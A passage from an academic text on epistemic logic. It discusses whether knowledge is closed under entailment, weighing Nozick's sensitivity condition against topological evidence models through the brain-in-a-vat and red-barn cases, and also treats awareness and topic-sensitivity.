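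To model the child's ignorance, a theory has to limit the arguments an agent has constructed. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel, in *Basic Beliefs and Argument-Based Beliefs*, do this by combining argumentation with *awareness logic*, in which agents have explicit attitudes only to what they are aware of. They drop the assumption that agents generate every well-formed argument from what they know, and examine the damage this does to standard rationality postulates for argumentation. Dense open sets do not lend themselves to such a restriction, because a topology already contains every argument the evidence makes available. (Impossible situations, like those in Sedlár's relevant version, are another way to separate sentences that are true at the same possible worlds.)

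### Should knowledge be closed under entailment?

Some philosophers think that even an ideal reasoner may know P and see that P entails Q without knowing Q. Nozick's sensitivity condition has this consequence. If you had no hands, you would normally notice, so on his theory you can know that you have them. But if you were a handless brain in a vat with artificial experiences, you would still believe that you were not one. On his theory you therefore do not know that you are not one, although this follows from your having hands.

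Baltag and colleagues keep closure and reject sensitivity. In their models, a true justification for "I have hands" is also a true justification for "I am not a handless brain in a vat". This knowledge is defeasible, which answers the worry that the sceptic is refuted too easily. As long as the vat is among the possible worlds, you do not know infallibly that you are not in it, or that you have hands. Knowledge is closed on either the everyday or the infallible standard, so a defender of closure can say that Nozick applies the first to the hands and the second to the vat.

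Saul Kripke's red-barn case seems to count more against the sensitivity condition than against closure. Suppose a driver sees a real red barn in an area full of barn façades, none of them red. If there were no red barn there, the driver would not believe there was one, because nothing else there looks like a red barn. But if there were no barn there, a façade of another colour might stand in its place, and the driver would still believe it was a barn. Under the sensitivity condition, the driver can know that this is a red barn but not that it is a barn.

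No topological evidence model gives this result, because any justification for "this is a red barn" is also one for "this is a barn". A driver who relies on the false generalisation "whatever looks like a barn around here is a barn", as in the original barn case, knows neither. But a driver knows both if they are certain that the object is red and looks like a barn, and their only further evidence is "whatever is red and looks like a barn around here is a barn", which is true.

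Neither topic-sensitive knowledge nor sensitive knowledge is closed under entailment, but closure fails in different cases for each. People who have never thought about brains in vats may know that they have hands without knowing that they are not handless brains in vats, because they do not grasp the topic. Once they understand the sceptic's story, the topic condition no longer prevents them from knowing that it is false.
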